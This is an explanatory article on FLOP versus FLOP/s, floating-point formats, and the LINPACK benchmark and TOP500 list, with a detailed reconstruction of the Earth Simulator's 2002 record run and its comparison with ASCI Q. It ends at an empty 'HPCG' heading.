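# TOP500, LINPACK and legal thresholds for AI training compute

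## What is the difference between FLOP and FLOP/s?

The TOP500 is a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers in the world, published every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by their speed on LINPACK, a benchmark program that solves a large system of linear equations, and gives that speed in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, holds first place on the November 2026 list with a LINPACK speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second (TOP500, 2026).

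Several laws on artificial intelligence also use floating-point operations, but most set thresholds for the total number rather than the number per second. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51* text, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The total is like an odometer reading, and the rate is like a speedometer reading. The total counts the operations used for a particular piece of work and grows as the work continues, while a supercomputer has a speed rating even when it is idle.

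The usual abbreviations differ only in whether the last letter is a capital: "FLOPs" commonly means a number of operations and "FLOPS" a speed. Dictionaries also disagree. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2023) compared six and found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "FLOP" as an operation per second, while *Chambers* defines it as an operation. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a European language model, gives the compute for the main stage of training as 5.5 × 10^10 "TFLOPs". That is a total of 5.5 × 10^22 operations, though on a chip's data sheet the same letters would normally mean trillions of operations per second. A forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, recommends FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the speed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025) also use "FLOP" for the total.

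Both units take the standard metric prefixes. Tera means 10^12, peta means 10^15, and exa means 10^18. A machine sustaining one exaflop/s would need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP.

### Floating-point numbers and precision

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. The number 6.02 × 10^23 is written with a few significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. A computer uses base 2 and stores a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. The exponent lets one format hold both very large and very small numbers. The AI Act's definition follows this description closely. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers, but does not specify how many bits each number has.

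The number of bits is the precision. A format with finitely many bits can represent only some of the real numbers, so the computer must round the others. *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (Higham, 2020) explains that the IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, requires the machine to round each result as if it had first computed it exactly. The size of the rounding error depends on the format. NVIDIA's guide for users of its chips, *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*, compares the 16-bit and 8-bit formats by storing the number 0.3952 in each. The table extends the comparison to 32 and 64 bits, with bit counts for the IEEE formats from lecture notes by Bueler. The significant bits include a leading 1 that the computer does not need to store.

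| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | 0.3952 becomes | Relative error | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 | 53 | 0.3952, to about 16 decimal places | about 10^-16 or less | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 0.39520001 | 0.000004% | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0.39526 | 0.016% | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.39453 | 0.17% | 3.4 × 10^38 |
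| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.40625 | 2.8% | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 5.1% | 57,344 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but only a third of its significant bits. FP8 comes in two variants because eight bits are too few for both a wide range and a tolerable error. The largest value in E4M3, one of these variants, is 448, and hardware makers disagree on what should happen when a program stores a larger number. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) documents that when a program stores 1,000, some implementations return 448 and others return an error value, both of which the specification permits.

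Small rounding errors also add up. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to 1 in BF16 gives 1. A program that repeats this addition a thousand times still gets 1, when the answer should be 2. In FP64 the same loop gives 2 to a dozen decimal places. Engineers accept low precision because the 16-bit formats are faster and take up less memory than FP32 on chips that support them, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* to training in low precision notes. LINPACK runs for TOP500 can't use these formats, because the rules in *The Linpack Benchmark* require 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

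### What counts as one operation

Even the count of operations depends on a convention. Higham counts an addition, a subtraction, a multiplication, a division or a square root as one operation each. *Terms*, an old Netlib lecture slide, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. The choice matters little for programs that spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices, because nearly all their operations are multiplications and additions.

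Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a matrix with a million entries. Each entry is the sum of 1,000 products, so computing it takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. The total is 1.999 billion FLOP. For matrices of size n, most people would round the total to 2n³. Nearly all of these operations come from repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum.

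Numerical analysts once counted that step as a single operation. Higham traces the habit to a 1978 paper by Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan, whose definition also included the work of finding the numbers in memory. The 1989 edition of the textbook *Matrix Computations* counted the step as two operations instead, and the rest of the field soon followed. An operation count from before then may therefore be half of today's count for the same calculation.

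Chip designers combined a multiplication and the addition that follows it into a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end and usually takes no longer than an addition alone. It counts as two operations, so a chip's rated speed can be twice the number of arithmetic instructions it completes per second. On a chip that gets its whole rating from fused multiply-adds, a program made up only of additions can reach at most half the rated speed.

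### Peak and achieved speed

The rated speed is the peak, which the TOP500 lists beside each LINPACK score. It is calculated rather than measured. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* page calls it "a paper computation": the number of additions and multiplications the machine can complete in one clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. Its example is an Intel Itanium 2 processor, which could complete four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. The June 2026 table from TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine with 13,789,440 cores, a clock of 1.55 billion cycles per second and a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, which works out to 128 operations per core per cycle.

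Achieved speed is the number of operations a program requires divided by the time it took to run. On LINPACK, LineShine reached 80% of its peak. Across the top ten machines on that list, the share ranges from 51% for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, to 82% for Fugaku in Japan. Much of the shortfall comes from arithmetic units waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from another part of the machine. Higham points out that in large computations, moving the data can take longer than the arithmetic.

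*IMD4 MFLOPS as a Performance Metric*, a section of a computer-architecture textbook, criticizes the use of one unit for both peak and benchmark speeds. The two speeds differ enough to change the ranking. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, would be first by peak speed, at 2.821 exaflop/s, but is second by LINPACK score, at 1.809 exaflop/s. Every machine in the top ten still reaches more than half of its peak on LINPACK, so the textbook's description of peak speed as "unrelated to actual performance" is too strong for that benchmark.

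### What training consists of

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are stored in matrices. To train a language model, developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers and multiplies these by one parameter matrix after another to predict the next token. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token to measure the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the same matrices to compute the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly and moves on to the next batch of text. Matrix multiplication makes up so much of this computation that *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research, omits the adjustment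 step from its count of training operations.

Training tolerates low precision better than most scientific computing does, though some parts of it need more precision than others. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for the parameters and the values passing forward, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for the gradients. Parameter adjustments are often tiny, and in BF16 they can vanish as 0.001 did above. One remedy, used in NVIDIA code examples, is to multiply in BF16 and keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32.

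### Turning a speed into a total

The conversion itself is short:

total (FLOP) = average speed (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine for climate models, led the TOP500 from June 2002 to June 2004. TOP500 lists its LINPACK speed as 35.86 teraflop/s, or 35.86 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed, performing 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 / (35.86 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,800 years. LineShine is about 61,000 times faster, and at its LINPACK speed would need 4.5 million seconds, or about 53 days. Using peak speeds instead shortens the times to about 7,700 years and 42 days.

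Some researchers use a unit that already multiplies speed by time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine running at one petaflop/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 116,000 petaflop-days. Despite the "day" in its name, the unit measures total computation, not how long the training took.

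These unit conversions do not predict how long a training run would take, because they use LINPACK speeds. LINPACK runs in FP64, while training uses shorter number formats that the same chips process much faster. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer in tenth place on the 2026 lists, shows how large the difference can be. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how researchers used it to train a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model's own report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the training at 15 trillion tokens and 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. At the LINPACK speed of Alps, 434.9 petaflop/s, that total would take about 179 days. The developers estimate that a realistic run takes about 90 days on 4,096 of the machine's GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. That implies an average of roughly 870 petaflop/s, about twice the LINPACK score and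 1.5 times the FP64 peak listed in the TOP500 table.

Training can look slow compared with the peak speed for those shorter numbers. The EngGPT2 developers report that their run averaged about 21% of their GPUs' theoretical peak. The run used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP over some 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 63 teraflop/s per GPU. Half as many GPUs running at that speed for twice as long would have performed the same total FLOP.

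## How were the Earth Simulator's peak and LINPACK figures produced?

The TOP500 lists the Earth Simulator with a peak of 40.96 teraflop/s and a LINPACK score of 35.86 teraflop/s. The peak is the product of a few numbers from the machine's design. The score comes from one long LINPACK run in the spring of 2002, and readers can retrace most of the arithmetic behind it from the published figures.

The Japanese government started the Earth Simulator project in 1997 to improve predictions of global environmental change. Japan's space agency, its atomic energy research institute and the Japan Marine Science and Technology Center (JAMSTEC) developed the machine, and the electronics company NEC manufactured it, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Earth Simulator* page. According to TOP500, the machine cost 60 billion yen and officially opened in Yokohama on March 11, 2002. Scientists used it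 to simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and the Earth's interior.

*The Earth Simulator System* (Habata, Yokokawa and Kitawaki, 2003) describes the target as a machine at least 1,000 times as powerful as the fastest one available when the project began. If that meant LINPACK speed, the project fell far short. The finished machine's LINPACK score was about 27 times the best score of 1997, which was 1.338 teraflop/s according to a table in Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* (2007).

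### The origin of the TOP500

The TOP500 began as market research by Hans Meuer, who from 1986 published yearly counts of the supercomputers that each major manufacturer had installed. By 1993 people could no longer tell much about a machine from its manufacturer's name. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* mentions the enormous gap in speed between the largest and smallest systems, and the arrival of machines with large numbers of processors. Meuer and his colleagues therefore switched to ranking individual machines by speed. *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1993) gives the aim as a better basis for statistics on high-performance computers.

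A ranking of 500 machines needed a measure of speed that was already available for nearly all of them, and LINPACK came closest. LINPACK was originally a library of subroutines for solving linear equations. An appendix to its 1979 manual listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee kept collecting results. *The LINPACK Benchmark: Past, Present, and Future* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident" and says the collection grew "more as a hobby than anything else". By 2002 the collection covered more than 1,300 computer systems.

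### From one chip to 40.96 teraflop/s

The Earth Simulator had 5,120 vector processors. A vector processor applies a single instruction to a whole row of numbers, in this case up to 256. It feeds the numbers through pipelines. An addition takes several clock cycles, but a pipeline can start a new one every cycle, so a full pipeline delivers one result per cycle.

JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES1) System Overview* describes eight sets of pipelines on each chip. Each set has one pipeline for additions and one for multiplications, and the two can run at the same time. The chip's clock ran at 500 MHz, or 500 million cycles per second. The peak of one processor is therefore:

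8 sets × 2 operations per cycle × 500 million cycles per second = 8 gigaflop/s

Each set also has a pipeline for divisions, which adds nothing to this figure because peak speed includes only additions and multiplications.

The sources disagree about the Earth Simulator's clock. The TOP500 entry describes the processor as "NEC 1GHz", while Habata and colleagues write that the vector pipelines ran at 1 GHz and other parts of the chip at 500 MHz. Eight sets of pipelines at 1 GHz would give 16 gigaflop/s, twice the 8 gigaflop/s given in every source. A labeled picture of the chip in Watanabe and Otsuka's conference slides, *The Whole Earth Simulator*, marks four areas with two pipeline numbers each: 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7. Judging by these labels, the chip probably had four physical sets, each running at 1 GHz and doing the work of two sets at 500 MHz. At two floating-point operations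 per cycle, four such sets would also give 8 gigaflop/s (4 × 2 × 1 billion).

The rest is multiplication. Eight processors shared 16 gigabytes of memory in a unit called a node, and the machine had 640 nodes:

8 gigaflop/s × 8 processors = 64 gigaflop/s per node

64 gigaflop/s × 640 nodes = 40,960 gigaflop/s = 40.96 teraflop/s

Engineers often rounded the peak down to 40 teraflops, which raised any percentage of peak they calculated from it. Habata and colleagues report that an atmospheric simulation reached 64.9% of peak, while Watanabe and Otsuka give 66.5% for the same speed, apparently because they divided by 40.

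The peak calculation leaves out the memory and the network, although NEC put much of its engineering effort into both. Each processor could exchange 32 gigabytes per second with memory, or one 64-bit number for every two operations at peak speed. A crossbar switch linked every node directly to every other, at 12.3 gigabytes per second in each direction. The switch took up 65 cabinets and needed 83,200 pairs of copper cables. Without it, the peak would still be 40.96 teraflop/s, but the nodes could not have worked together on one problem.

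### How HPL works

The TOP500 score requires the whole machine to solve one problem: a system of n linear equations with n unknowns. The coefficients form an n × n matrix, called A, and the right-hand sides form a column, called b. The matrix is dense, which means that almost none of its entries are zero. Most entrants use a free program called High Performance LINPACK, or HPL. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet describe what it does:

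1. The processors fill A and b with pseudorandom numbers.
2. They wait until all of them are ready, and the timer starts.
3. They factorize the matrix, which takes nearly all the time.
4. They solve for the unknowns, and the timer stops. The program uses the time of the slowest processor.
5. They generate A and b again and check the solution against them.

Factorizing is a form of the elimination that students learn for two or three equations. The program subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from those below, and continues until the last equation has one unknown left. The remaining coefficients form a triangular matrix, U, and the multipliers form another, L, so the method is called LU factorization. The program then solves the last equation and works back up, substituting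 each value it finds.

Rounding can ruin this procedure, even with two equations. For example, x and y are both very close to 1 in the solution to 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2. To remove x from the second equation, a computer subtracts 10,000 times the first, which leaves −9,999y = −9,998. If it keeps only three significant digits, this rounds to −10,000y = −10,000, so y = 1. Putting this back into the first equation gives x = 0 instead of about 1. If the computer swaps the two equations first, the multiplier is 0.0001 instead of 10,000, and it gets x = 1 and y = 1. In partial pivoting, the program prevents the bad case by finding the largest remaining coefficient in the column before each elimination and moving its equation to the top.

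Keeping every processor busy is the hard part on a large machine. Finished rows and columns drop out as elimination proceeds, so a processor that held only the top left corner of the matrix would soon run out of work. HPL divides the matrix into small square blocks and assigns them to the processors in rotation, so that each has work almost until the end. It also handles the columns in groups. The processors that hold one group factorize it and send the result to the others, which then update the rest of the matrix by matrix multiplication. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes an option called look-ahead, which gives the next group of columns priority so that the other processors don't have to wait for it.

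Working in blocks lets a processor use each number many times after fetching it from memory. The original LINPACK code worked on one column at a time and fetched or stored about one number per operation. Multiplying two blocks of 200 × 200 numbers takes about 16 million operations, but the two blocks and their product contain only 120,000 numbers. This reuse is one reason LINPACK scores can come so close to peak.

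### Where the operation count comes from

HPL measures time, but it does not measure the number of operations. The number comes from a formula:

LINPACK score = (2/3 n³ + 2n²) / time in seconds

The main term, 2/3 n³, comes from the elimination. Removing the first unknown changes about n² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one addition. Removing the second changes about (n − 1)², and so on down to 1. These squares add up to about n³/3 changes, at two operations each. The smaller term, 2n², covers the steps that involve b, including the substitution at the end.

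The formula slightly overcounts the operations for a small matrix. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet list the operations that the original code needs to factorize a matrix with n = 100: 328,350 additions and 333,300 multiplications, or 661,650 in total. The formula's main term gives 666,667. The difference is under 1%, and that percentage shrinks as n grows. Neither total includes the code's more than 10,000 comparisons and more than 5,000 absolute-value operations, many of which are used to find the largest coefficient in each column.

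Many processors have hardware counters that record how many arithmetic instructions they complete, but a reading from these counters would differ from the formula's result. HPL, for example, has several processors repeat one part of the calculation because that is quicker than waiting for a single processor to send out the answer. A hardware counter would include the repeated operations, but the formula does not. An operator can therefore raise the score only by finishing sooner or choosing a better n, not by adding unnecessary arithmetic.

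A fixed count does create another loophole, because an operator can solve the equations with fewer operations than the formula assumes. Volker Strassen's method for matrix multiplication splits each matrix into quarters and needs seven multiplications of the smaller matrices instead of the usual eight. An operator who used it would perform about seven-eighths of the multiplications and get credit for all of them. The Earth Simulator's score was 87.5% of its peak, almost exactly seven-eighths. If it had applied Strassen's method once throughout at the same arithmetic rate, its score would have been 100% of peak, ignoring some extra additions. Splitting the quarters again would have raised the score to 114%.

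### Rules and checks

The TOP500 closes this loophole by requiring LU factorization with partial pivoting and the standard operation count, which rules out Strassen's method. Dongarra's *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (2001), published a few months before the Earth Simulator's run, gave looser ground rules that allowed solution "by some method". But by July 2002, Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet were already describing the ban on Strassen's method as a TOP500 condition. Entrants may still write their own program or replace parts of HPL with code tuned to their machine.

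The accuracy check catches wrong answers. HPL multiplies A by the solution x, subtracts b, and scales what is left:

‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ × n × ε)

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix or a column of numbers, and ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10^-16. An exact solution gives 0, and ordinary rounding gives a value of about 1 or less. Rounding errors in FP32 are more than 500 million times as large as in 64-bit arithmetic, so a solution computed entirely in FP32 would normally fail by a wide margin.

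This check alone can't enforce the rule that all arithmetic must be 64-bit. A program could factorize the matrix quickly in low precision, then use FP64 to calculate how far off the answer is. It could correct the answer using the low-precision factors, and repeat the FP64 calculation and correction until the answer is as accurate as a full FP64 solution and passes the check. TOP500 therefore bans this technique by name, along with software that imitates floating-point arithmetic using integers.

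A machine's users or its vendor submit its results, and the LINPACK numbers go to Dongarra. In its call for participation, TOP500 asks submitters to accept that their information is correct "to the best of your knowledge". The organizers compare sources and, for a random sample of systems, ask the supplier to put them in direct contact with the site. They reserve the right to verify any result independently and to remove a machine with or without a reason. Submitters agree that no court may review such decisions. A machine built mainly to score well on LINPACK is not eligible.

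An independent repeat of the run is therefore possible but not routine. The accuracy check shows that some computer solved the equations, but the list relies largely on the submitter for the elapsed time and the hardware description. Some scores in the list do not come from a run on the listed machine. According to a TOP500 page on the list's columns, the organizers sometimes estimated a score from two machines of other sizes, adjusted a score for a different clock speed, or used the result of the next smaller system.

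### The record run

JAMSTEC's *Awards* page attributes the Earth Simulator's LINPACK score of 35.86 teraflop/s to the "full node configuration", meaning a run on the whole machine. The TOP500 entry lists the peak speed as Rpeak and the LINPACK score as Rmax. It also lists two problem sizes. Nmax is the n that produced the score, 1,075,200, and Nhalf is the n at which the machine reached half that speed.

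A matrix with n = 1,075,200 has 1.156 × 10^12 entries. At 8 bytes each, they fill about 9.2 terabytes, and the machine had about 10 terabytes of memory. Operators choose n and usually make it as large as memory allows, because larger problems run at higher speeds. Netlib suggests using about 80% of memory and leaving the rest for the operating system. The Earth Simulator's operators used about 90%, or 84% if each node's 16 gigabytes were binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

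The matrix size, 1,075,200, also seems to have been chosen because it divides evenly among the 5,120 processors, so each could take 210 columns. Nhalf divides evenly too, at 52 columns per processor.

The credited work is 2/3 × 1,075,200³, or about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2n² term adds only 0.0003%. Dividing the work by the score gives the length of the run:

8.29 × 10^17 FLOP / (35.86 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 23,100 seconds, or about 6.4 hours

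This duration is inferred from the other figures, but we can check the method against an earlier run. In April 2002 the machine scored 35.61 teraflop/s using 638 of its 640 nodes, with n = 1,041,216. The formula implies that this run took 5.9 hours. THOCP's *Earth Simulator System*, a page on a computer history site, gives 5.8 hours.

Two more nodes raised the peak by 0.3%, but the LINPACK score rose by 0.7%. The larger matrix may explain part of the difference, and further tuning may have helped. Later accounts often mix up the two runs. The IPSJ Computer Museum combines the final score with the earlier run's 87.2% efficiency, and Netlib's table still lists the earlier result for 2002 to 2004. Route Fifty's *U.S. gains in supercomputing but loses top spot* (2002) gives a speed of nearly 36 teraflop/s but the earlier run's 5,104 processors.

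The table compares both runs with the 2001 result for ASCI White, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the previous leader. Its figures come from Netlib and TOP500. The last two rows follow from the formula.

| | Earth Simulator, April 2002 | Earth Simulator, TOP500 entry | ASCI White, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors in the run | 5,104 | 5,120 | 7,424 |
| Their combined peak (teraflop/s) | 40.83 | 40.96 | 11.14 |
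| LINPACK score (teraflop/s) | 35.61 | 35.86 | 7.226 |
| Share of peak | 87.2% | 87.5% | 64.9% |
| Size of problem, n | 1,041,216 | 1,075,200 | 518,096 |
| n at half speed | 265,408 | 266,240 | 179,000 |
| Credited work (FLOP) | 7.5 × 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^17 | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| Inferred duration (hours) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

ASCI White looks less efficient in the TOP500 than it does here. TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) list gives the same score but 8,192 processors and a peak of 12.288 teraflop/s, for an efficiency of 58.8%. According to Netlib's table, the run used only 7,424 processors, so the TOP500 entry appears to combine a score from part of the machine with the peak of all of it. The Earth Simulator was more efficient by either calculation, by 29 percentage points using the TOP500 peak for ASCI White and by 23 using the peak of the 7,424 processors.

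### Why the size of the matrix matters

On a matrix with n = 266,240, the Earth Simulator ran at about 17.9 teraflop/s, half of its final score. That matrix takes up about 0.57 terabytes, and the formula gives a solution time of about 12 minutes. The record run used a matrix four times as wide and took more than 30 times as long.

The computer performs fewer operations per second on small problems because its processors spend a larger share of their time exchanging data, searching for the largest coefficient and waiting for one another. That share falls as the problem grows, because doubling the number of equations, n, multiplies the arithmetic operations by eight but the matrix entries by only four.

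Dongarra's 2001 report shows the same effect on NEC's SX-6, whose design was the basis for the Earth Simulator. One SX-6 processor had a peak of 8 gigaflop/s. With n = 100 and the required unmodified code, it reached 1.16 gigaflop/s, or 15% of peak. With n = 1,000 and code that NEC could rewrite, it reached 7.58 gigaflop/s, or 95%. Eight such processors, with the same combined peak as one Earth Simulator node, reached only 65% of their peak at n = 1,000 because each had too little work in a calculation that took about 16 milliseconds.

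The Earth Simulator had 640 times as many processors as that eight-processor machine and still reached 87.5% of its peak, because its operators could choose an n more than 1,000 times as large. Habata and colleagues also ran LINPACK on parts of the machine, from 1,024 processors upward. The speed grew in proportion to the number of processors, and every run exceeded 85% of peak. The network contributed to this by giving any two nodes the same direct connection however many others were in use.

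Nhalf, the problem size at which a machine reaches half its LINPACK score, roughly indicates how much that score depends on a very large problem. The Earth Simulator's Nhalf was 25% of its largest n, and ASCI White's was 35%. The comparison is approximate because the largest n also depends on a machine's memory capacity.

### The lead over ASCI White and the American reaction

On the June 2002 list, the Earth Simulator's score was 4.96 times that of ASCI White. *TOP500 Supercomputers for June 2002* (2002) called the jump "unparalleled in the history of the TOP500". Route Fifty, a government technology publication, reported that the machine was faster than the next 12 on the list combined. The November list included a new American machine, ASCI Q at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as two separate systems that took second and third place with 7.727 teraflop/s each. Together they had half the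 Earth Simulator's peak.

The news had reached the American public in April, after the earlier run. *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. "Falls Back"* (Farber, 2002) is a mailing-list copy of a New York Times article by John Markoff. Dongarra told Markoff, "we have a Computenik on our hands", a reference to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Thomas Sterling, a supercomputer designer at the California Institute of Technology, said the Japanese had "a level of will that we haven't achieved".

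Markoff connected the result to differences in spending and design. The United States had built its largest machines mainly to simulate weapons, and had put less effort into fields such as climate modeling. Most American designers had also given up the vector processors pioneered by the American Seymour Cray, and instead built supercomputers from thousands of standard chips. American universities and agencies had tried to buy NEC's vector machines during the previous decade, but the Commerce Department and members of Congress resisted, complaining that NEC was selling below cost.

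David Farber, who ran the mailing list, disagreed with the alarm in a note above the article. He suggested that the American approach of linking many smaller computers might prove much more powerful in the long run, and that conventional supercomputers might become "dinosaurs". In *Success Of Japan's Earth Simulator To Spur Big Changes*, Nance (2002) described "soul searching" among supercomputer specialists that September and reported that federal officials expected important changes in policy.

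The Earth Simulator dropped from first place to third in November 2004. Its score stayed at 35.86 teraflop/s in every list, and by November 2008 that score placed it 74th.

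## How well does a LINPACK score predict performance on other work?

A LINPACK score predicts a machine's speed well on programs that mostly multiply large matrices, but poorly on programs that need new data from memory for nearly every operation. The Earth Simulator ran LINPACK at 87.5% of its peak speed and a model of the atmosphere at about 65%. In *Performance Modeling the Earth Simulator and ASCI Q*, Kerbyson, Hoisie and Wasserman report that a program from an American weapons laboratory reached only 5% of peak on the processors of NEC's closely related SX-6.

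### Operations per byte

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of floating-point operations it performs for each byte it moves between the processor and memory. Together with the memory's bandwidth, the number of bytes it can transfer per second, this sets a limit on speed:

speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this limit the roofline, because on a graph it slopes upward as intensity rises and then runs flat at peak speed.

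Suppose a program adds a multiple of one column of numbers to another, as the original LINPACK code did over and over. For each entry, the processor reads two 8-byte numbers, performs a multiplication and an addition, and writes one number back. That is 2 FLOP for 24 bytes, an intensity of 1/12 FLOP per byte. An Earth Simulator processor had a peak of 8 gigaflop/s and a bandwidth of 32 gigabytes per second, so its limit on this task was:

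32 gigabytes/s × 1/12 FLOP per byte = 2.7 gigaflop/s, or 33% of peak

A processor in ASCI Q, the American machine at Los Alamos, had a peak speed of 2.5 gigaflop/s, but its bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second limited it to 0.17 gigaflop/s on this task, or 7% of peak. The Earth Simulator's processor had 3.2 times the peak speed, but its limit was 16 times as high.

That difference disappears when a program multiplies blocks of a matrix, as HPL does. Multiplying two blocks of 200 × 200 numbers has an intensity of about 17 FLOP per byte, so even ASCI Q's memory could supply data for 33 gigaflop/s, far more than the processor could use. Both processors could run close to peak, so the sixteenfold difference in bandwidth would hardly affect their LINPACK scores.

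The roofline is only an upper limit, because it leaves out the network between processors and assumes that the program keeps every arithmetic unit supplied with work.

### The Earth Simulator's own applications

Habata and colleagues report that the atmosphere model AFES ran at 26.58 teraflop/s on the Earth Simulator, 74% of the machine's LINPACK score. AFES uses a spectral method, which describes quantities such as wind and temperature as sums of waves around the globe. Converting the waves to values on a grid involves many sums of the same kind as those in matrix multiplication, which helps explain the high speed.

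According to Kerbyson and colleagues, the Earth Simulator's planners first estimated that atmospheric programs would run at 5 teraflop/s, or 12.5% of peak, and their goal of a thousandfold increase applied to atmospheric research. AFES, an atmospheric program, ran five times as fast as they had estimated, even though the machine's LINPACK score fell far short of a thousandfold increase.

A simulation of turbulence reached 16.4 teraflop/s, or 40% of peak. It relied on Fourier transforms, which perform fewer operations on each number than matrix multiplication does and require the nodes to exchange a lot of data. The turbulence and AFES results probably show the machine near its best on scientific work, because the Earth Simulator project developed AFES itself and one of the machine's engineers led the turbulence simulation.

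### The comparison with ASCI Q

Kerbyson, Hoisie and Wasserman of Los Alamos wanted to know how large an ASCI Q would have to be to match the Earth Simulator on the laboratory's own work. They chose two programs, SAGE and Sweep3D. SAGE simulates shock waves and other flows on a grid that it refines where more detail is needed. Sweep3D simulates particles such as neutrons moving through a material, and its calculations sweep across the grid from one corner to the opposite one. They estimated that programs of these two types used most of the computing time on the weapons laboratories' machines.

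Researchers who had little access to the Earth Simulator predicted its speed with a formula for each program. Each formula adds the time a processor spends computing its part of the grid and the time it spends exchanging data with other processors. On six American machines, the predictions for one program, SAGE, were off by 3% to 5% on average and by 12.6% at worst.

The researchers did not know how fast a single Earth Simulator processor would run each program, so they repeated the calculation for speeds from 5% to 30% of peak. Their measurements on the SX-6 suggested the bottom of that range. SAGE reached 5% of peak there, and Sweep3D did worse because its main loop could not use the vector hardware. On ASCI Q's processors, SAGE reached about 10% and Sweep3D about 14%.

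If both programs run at 5% of peak, an enlarged ASCI Q would need a peak of 40 teraflop/s to match the Earth Simulator on SAGE, but only 12 teraflop/s to match it on Sweep3D. Much of this difference comes from the network. SAGE sends large messages, and the Earth Simulator's network could carry almost 40 times as much data per second between nodes as ASCI Q's. Sweep3D sends many small messages, so the delay before each one arrives matters more. That delay was 8.6 microseconds on the Earth Simulator and 5 microseconds on ASCI Q.

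Kerbyson and colleagues took a weighted average for a mixture of 40% SAGE and 60% Sweep3D and got 23 teraflop/s. The table extends their method to other mixtures. It has two columns for ASCI Q because their paper gives the machine's peak as 20 teraflop/s in the text and 30 in one of its own tables, apparently for different numbers of nodes.

| Share of SAGE in the work | ASCI Q peak needed to match (teraflop/s) | Earth Simulator's speed relative to a 20-teraflop/s ASCI Q | Relative to a 30-teraflop/s ASCI Q |
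|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 23 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 32 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 40 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The Earth Simulator's LINPACK score was 2.3 times the combined score of the two halves of ASCI Q, which had a total peak of about 20 teraflop/s. None of the workload mixtures gives it as large a lead over a machine of that size, and on Sweep3D alone it would be slower.

The average also depends on which machine's time the percentages describe. A figure of 23 teraflop/s is right if the Earth Simulator spends 40% of its time on SAGE. But the paper's evidence for the mixture comes from American machines, where particle transport took 50% to 80% of the time in many simulations. If the 40% refers to time on ASCI Q, the same figures give a match at about 17 teraflop/s, and even the smaller ASCI Q would outperform the Earth Simulator.

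Rewriting the programs could change the result more than any choice of mixture. If both programs reached 30% of peak on the Earth Simulator's processors, ASCI Q would need a peak of 75 teraflop/s to match the Earth Simulator on the 40:60 mixture. Neither program was well tuned for ASCI Q either, so they could also have run faster there.

### HPCG

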